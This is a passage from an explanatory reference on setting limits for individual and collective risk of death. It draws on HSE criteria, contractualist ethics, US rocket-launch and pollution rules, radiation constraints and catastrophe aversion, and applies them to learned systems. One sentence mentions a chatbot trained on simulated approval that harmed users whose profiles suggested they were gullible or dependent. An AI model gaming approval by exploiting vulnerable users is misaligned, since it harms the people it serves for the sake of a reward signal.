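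The operator could detect the problem by calculating the risk to a hypothetical user who stayed all year, which would be 1.2 in 1,000, or 12 times the public limit. But the assumed pattern of use has to be realistic. Nobody has the same operation every month, so a surgical system shouldn't fail the test because 12 operations a year would be too dangerous. For risks that people face only once, the operator would need a separate budget for collective risk to stop the total from growing with each new person.

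## Is a limit on each person's risk justified, and is it enough?

A limit on each person's risk is easiest to justify when some people bear the risk and others get the benefit. The limit is not enough by itself, because it doesn't restrict how many people may bear that risk, or how many of them may die. Regulators of rocket launches, radiation and air pollution therefore consider the total risk across everyone as well as each person's risk.

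### What each person can claim

Under HSE's equity-based criterion, people have a right to protection that benefits to others can't override. Holmes's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal paper by an HSE official, quotes British policy that some risks may be too serious to permit "irrespective of the economic consequences". The quoted policy describes this right but doesn't explain why people have it.

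One explanation comes from contractualism, the theory that right actions are those we could justify to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued for this view in 1998, as Suikkanen recounts in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. In the theory's usual form, we compare one person's objection with another's, so many small objections can't add up to outweigh a large one.

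Imagine a taxi fleet that saves each of a million passengers 100 minutes a year by passing ten cyclists so closely that each has a 1 in 100 chance of dying. Together, the passengers save about 190 years. If each cyclist has 40 years left to live, the total expected loss is 4 years of life, so adding up gains and losses favours the close passes. But each cyclist has an expected loss of 146 days, while no passenger would lose more than 100 minutes if the cars kept their distance. The cyclists could therefore reasonably reject the policy.

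The same comparison justifies allowing smaller risks. If we count death only as lost time, a cyclist's expected loss at a risk of about 1 in 210,000 is 100 minutes, the same as the passenger's, and below that risk the passenger has the stronger objection. The argument therefore supports protecting the cyclists, but it doesn't justify HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 or any other fixed limit. In this case, HSE's limit would allow about 21 times the risk at which the two losses are equal.

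A fixed limit can also be too strict. If the passengers were patients who each faced a 1 in 50 risk of dying on a slower trip, their objections would be stronger than the cyclists', and a limit that applied regardless of the benefits would be hard to justify to them. The practical advantage of a fixed limit is that it doesn't depend on an operator's own estimate of how much its customers gain.

### Fairness before and after a draw

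Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's objections. The *ex ante* version considers each person's prospects before the outcome is settled, and the *ex post* version considers what eventually happens to them. Suppose a disease would kill 100 children in a million, and a vaccine would prevent those deaths but kill one child in a million through a side effect. The vaccine improves every child's prospects. *Ex post*, however, the child it kills has as strong an objection as any one of the 100 would have had without it, and contractualists may not add those 100 objections together.

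Frick (2015) addresses how to "count the numbers without aggregating", a phrase from the subtitle of *Contractualism and social risk*. In the vaccine case, considering each child's prospects takes the numbers into account without aggregating, because the number of children saved affects each child's chance of survival.

A limit on individual risk also applies to each person's chance of harm before the outcome is known, so a lottery that few people would find fair can satisfy it. If a system kills one person in a million, chosen at random, everyone's risk before the draw is 1 in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes an equitable process from an equitable distribution of the eventual deaths. The draw is an equitable process, and if everyone shared the benefit, they might all have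 had reason to agree to it.

A person selected by a draw can reply that the operator had the result before the system acted and could still have stopped it. That reply isn't available to someone killed by an undetectable fault, because nobody could have known who would die until it was too late. This difference is a good reason to apply the limit after each draw as well as before it.

Drawing more often also helps. In the two-group example, the cap left half of group B at twice the limit if one draw decided their treatment for the whole year. If the year instead had 100 episodes, each with a separate coin toss and a risk of 2 in a million for bold treatment, about 95 per cent of the group would end the year with a total risk between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. But about 46 per cent would still be slightly over the limit, so the operator would need exposure accounts to stop bold treatment before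 a person exceeded the limit.

*Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* (1989) describes fairness before the draw as the more controversial kind of fairness, and suggests taking historical inequity into account. A repeated lottery could do this, for example, by lowering the chance of selection for people who have already borne more than their share of risk.

### Consent, pay and the tenfold gap

HSE's limit for workers is ten times its limit for the public, and the obvious reasons are consent and benefit. In its document on nuclear risk, HSE observes that people accept some risks for a personal benefit such as pay, but want the risks that others impose on them to be very low by comparison. HSE puts the risk from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100 a year, ten times its limit for workers.

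The gap shrinks to about fivefold over a lifetime, because people spend only part of their lives at work. Someone who spent 40 years at the workers' limit would have a 3.9 per cent chance of dying from the hazard, compared with 0.8 per cent for someone who spent 80 years at the public limit.

*Equity in Social Risk* describes a test under which benefits justify unequal risks if nobody would want to swap their own combination of risk and benefit for somebody else's. For example, a worker might receive £9,000 a year for bearing an extra 9 in 10,000 risk of death, or £10 for each one-in-a-million chance. If the worker would have accepted £5 for each such chance and a nearby resident would have demanded £20, neither wants to swap, so the difference in risk passes the test. If the worker would also have demanded £20 but had no other job to go to, the worker would prefer the resident's position,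 so the difference fails.

These arguments support a higher limit for workers who understand the risk, receive something for it and could leave, but they are not a reason to make the limit ten times higher rather than three or thirty times.

They are also weak grounds for applying the workers' limit to users of a learned system. A taxi passenger who knows the average risk has not agreed to be one of the 1,000 people who bear all of it. The chatbot trained on simulated approval harmed users whose profiles suggested they were gullible or dependent, and their approval is poor evidence of consent. The argument for the workers' limit applies much better to a paid test driver who knows the dangers.

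When the person at risk also gets the benefit, the limit should account for both the risk and the benefit. Surgery with a 2 in 10,000 risk of death would exceed the public limit, but if it prevented a 50 in 10,000 risk of death from disease, the patient's chance of dying would fall by 48 in 10,000. A limit that counted only the risk from surgery would rule out the operation and leave the patient less safe.

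### How many people bear the risk

The main objection to individual limits is that they don't account for how many people are at risk. *Against "Individual Risk"* (Adler, 2005) surveys the American agencies that rely on them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists a carcinogenic substance as hazardous waste if dumping it in unregulated landfills would give highly exposed people a risk of death above 1 in 10,000. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has generally treated the risk from a workplace carcinogen as significant if it is above 1 in 1,000 for any worker.

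Many of these thresholds apply to a lifetime, whereas HSE's apply to a year. Spread evenly over 70 years, a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 700,000 a year. But a stricter threshold has the same problem, as Adler shows with three hazards that each give everyone exposed a 1 in a million risk of death. The last column assumes that deaths are independent:

| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
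|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Workplace toxin | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Chemical in drinking water | 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

HSE's figures lead to the same difficulty on a larger scale. If 60 million people each faced a risk of 9 in 100,000 a year, everyone's risk would be within the public limit, but 5,400 people would be expected to die each year. A factory that exposed 1,000 neighbours to a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year would break the limit, though it would be expected to kill one person every five years.

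The larger case is close to that of road traffic in Britain. In the early 1990s, HSE put traffic deaths at over 5,000 a year. In a population of about 56 million, that was an average annual risk of roughly 1 in 11,000, just under the public limit.

The lower threshold has a similar weakness. According to Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007), rules that dismiss sufficiently small risks are widespread in American regulation. HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk is a 1 in a million chance of death per year, but if 60 million people bore that risk, 60 would be expected to die each year. HSE doesn't dismiss such risks entirely, since the law still requires operators to reduce them where that is reasonably practicable.

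Contractualism can't explain why a risk is worse when more people share it, at least if it considers only each person's own prospects. Somebody with a 9 in 100,000 risk of death has the same objection whether 60 people or 60 million share that risk. To explain the difference, we need a principle that counts the deaths.

Adler concludes that regulators should base their choices on population risk (what this reference calls collective risk) or on another measure that reflects how many people are exposed. This is a strong argument against relying on an individual limit alone, but it doesn't justify dropping the limit, because with only a cap on expected deaths, a policy could again put all the risk on a thousand people.

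Adler also questions what "individual risk" means. Regulators usually treat it as a frequency, such as the share of similarly exposed people who die. He argues that a better basis is Bayesian risk, meaning how strongly the evidence supports expecting a death. The distinction matters when nobody knows which trait puts the 1,000 people in danger. The best estimate for each of the million may then be 1 in a million, and the policy seems to meet the limit. Discovering the trait would show that the policy breaches the limit, so a limit based only on what the operator knows could reward the operator for not looking. Regulators would also need to require a search for such traits.

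### Rules that limit both

American rules for commercial rocket launches cap both collective and individual risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* set these limits for each launch, in casualties, which include serious injuries as well as deaths:

| | Public | People working on neighbouring operations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties in the whole group | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
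| Any one person's chance of becoming a casualty | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Group size at which both limits allow the same total | 100 | 20 |

The last row is the collective limit divided by the individual limit. If 50 members of the public were each at the individual limit, the expected number of casualties would be half the collective limit. If a million people were at risk, the collective limit would restrict their average risk to 1 in 10 billion, although a few of them could still face up to 1 in a million. The individual limit mainly protects small, highly exposed groups, and the collective limit prevents the total from growing with the population. (The collective limit for the public leaves out people in aircraft, for whom there is a separate rule.)

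The individual limits differ by a factor of ten, as HSE's do, but the collective limits differ only by a factor of two. A higher limit for each worker therefore doesn't have to mean a proportional increase in total casualties.

Both limits apply per launch, so neither controls the total risk over a year. Someone exposed to a risk of 1 in a million at each of 100 launches in a year would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. The amount of risk allowed also depends on how the activity is defined. In a 2016 rule, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, gave launch and re-entry separate collective budgets, but it required operators to add together the risks from three kinds of hazard within the launch budget. The agency later suggested an annual risk budget for the whole industry, with limits for each mission based on what the vehicle could do. SpARC, an advisory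 committee with members from the launch industry, discussed the idea but did not agree on any approach.

EPA (1989) combined the number of people protected and individual risk differently in its rule on benzene, an air pollutant that causes cancer. One aim was to keep "the greatest number of persons possible" at or below a stated lifetime risk. This aim counts how many people a measure protects, but gives no credit for reducing a risk that remains above the stated level. An agency with only this aim might bring many people who were slightly above the level below it instead of helping a few who were far above it.

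Checking the most exposed person's risk guards against that choice. When Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1990, it first required polluters to use the best available technology. Adler explains that EPA then had to consider stricter standards if the most exposed person's excess cancer risk was still above 1 in a million.

Radiation protection starts with total exposure and adds restrictions on individual doses. "Optimisation" means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. According to ICRP's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, individual doses from each source are restricted to avoid "severely inequitable outcomes" of optimisation. Elsewhere, ICRP bases these restrictions on justice, so that nobody bears an unfair burden of risk.

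For example, a repair might give one experienced worker a dose of 15 millisieverts, or three less practised workers 6 millisieverts each. Sending the experienced worker minimises the total dose, since 15 is less than 18. A constraint of 10 millisieverts per person would require sending the other three instead, which adds 3 millisieverts to the total.

The constraint in this example is below the British limit of 20 millisieverts a year, and ICRP's history shows why a lower constraint can be useful. Before 1990, ICRP used the dose limit itself to restrict unfair trade-offs. It then redefined the limit as the boundary of unacceptable risk, which was too high for that purpose, so it introduced lower constraints. A developer who adopted HSE's upper limit for a learned system could face the same problem, because a distribution of risk can be unfair even when no one's risk is close to intolerable.

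Travis (1988) proposed a single risk limit, lower for larger populations, above which regulators would act whatever the cost. If the limit were inversely proportional to the number of people exposed, it would cap the expected number of deaths. With a cap of 60 deaths a year, 600,000 people could each bear an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, but 60 million people could each bear only 1 in a million. A person's protection would then depend on how many others were exposed, which is hard to explain as an individual right. Using two separate limits makes it clearer that one protects each person and the other restricts the number of deaths.

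### Equal risks and large death tolls

Spreading risk more equally makes the actual number of deaths less predictable, even when the expected number stays the same. Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

Two people are enough to show why. Let their risks be p and q, with p + q fixed and deaths independent:

chance of no deaths = 1 − (p + q) + pq

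chance of exactly one death = (p + q) − 2pq

chance of two deaths = pq

Making the risks more equal increases pq, the chance that both people die. The chance of no deaths rises by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one death falls. If one person is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one person will die. If each has a 50 per cent risk, there is a 25 per cent chance of no deaths and a 25 per cent chance of two. Someone who prefers equal risks must therefore prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death, while someone who is averse to catastrophes prefers the one certain death.

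The same effect appears in larger groups. If deaths are independent, the variance of the death toll is the sum of everyone's p(1 − p), where p is a person's risk of death, and it is greatest when a fixed total risk is spread equally. With one expected death, the variance is 0 if one person is certain to die, 0.999 if a thousand people share the risk equally and 0.999999 if a million do. Once individual risks are near HSE's limits, spreading them further therefore has almost no effect on the chance of a large toll, so Keeney's conflict is a weak objection to such limits when deaths are independent.

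*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports evidence on whether people prefer the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people or N independent risks of 1/N each. In a large population, the independent risks would give a 37 per cent chance of no deaths and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The results suggest that most people prefer the certain loss in such choices because they are averse to catastrophes. This is the lottery that seemed unfair to the person selected, which shows how much the answer can depend on whether people think about the total or the individual.

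Deaths with a common cause are a more serious difficulty. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that Keeney's result is less relevant to real catastrophes because it assumes independent risks, and extends the analysis to linked risks. A learned system can link risks by repeating the same error everywhere. If a faulty update had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing all of a million users, each person's annual risk would be 1 in a million and the expected number of deaths would be one a year. Both figures would be the same if the users' risks were independent, but the variance in the number of deaths would be about a million times smaller.

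Neither an individual limit nor a cap on expected deaths would distinguish the two cases. HSE has a criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people, but its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year would permit the faulty update. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for accidents that kill a million people would be 1 in 100 million a year, and the update would exceed it a hundredfold.

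A developer would need to justify such a scale for its own system. HSE based its criterion on the risk to people around industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged that risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

### What it costs to spread risk

Spreading risk among more people increases the total risk, by an amount that depends on how much more dangerous the alternatives are. Transport planners face this trade-off when they route lorries carrying hazardous goods, because the safest route overall sends every lorry past the same homes. One way to share the risk is to cap the difference in risk between zones.

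In an invented example, three routes pass through separate zones and cause 10, 12 and 20 expected deaths per million trips. The planner has a million trips to allocate:

| Routes used | Expected deaths in each zone on the route | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safest route only | 10 | 10 |
| Two safest, with equal risk | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| All three, with equal risk | 4.3 | 12.9 |

Using the second route cuts the highest zone's risk by 45 per cent and raises total deaths by 9 per cent. Adding the third cuts the highest risk by a further 21 per cent but adds another 18 per cent to total deaths. Sharing risk a little can therefore add relatively few deaths, while making it completely equal can add many more if that requires a much more dangerous route.

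Zones with equal total risk can still expose their residents to unequal risk. If the first zone had 100,000 residents and the third only 1,000, equal expected deaths would give each resident of the third zone 100 times the risk of a resident of the first. A limit on each person's risk would restrict traffic through the smaller zone much sooner.

Launch operators face costs of this kind when safety limits restrict where and when they can fly. The SpARC committee argues that the American limits may be stricter than necessary. The limits date from thresholds that federal launch sites adopted more than 15 years ago, and operators now also have to count risk to ships outside the launch and landing areas within the same totals. SpARC reports that this reduces the days and times available for launches and raises costs, but doesn't estimate by how much in its recommendation.

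It also reports that strict limits on flying over land encourage operators to send almost all their flights over the ocean, often over the same places, which increases the risk there. Keeping the collective risk low can therefore concentrate risk on people at sea. The individual limit still caps each person's risk from a single launch, but that risk can build up over many launches.
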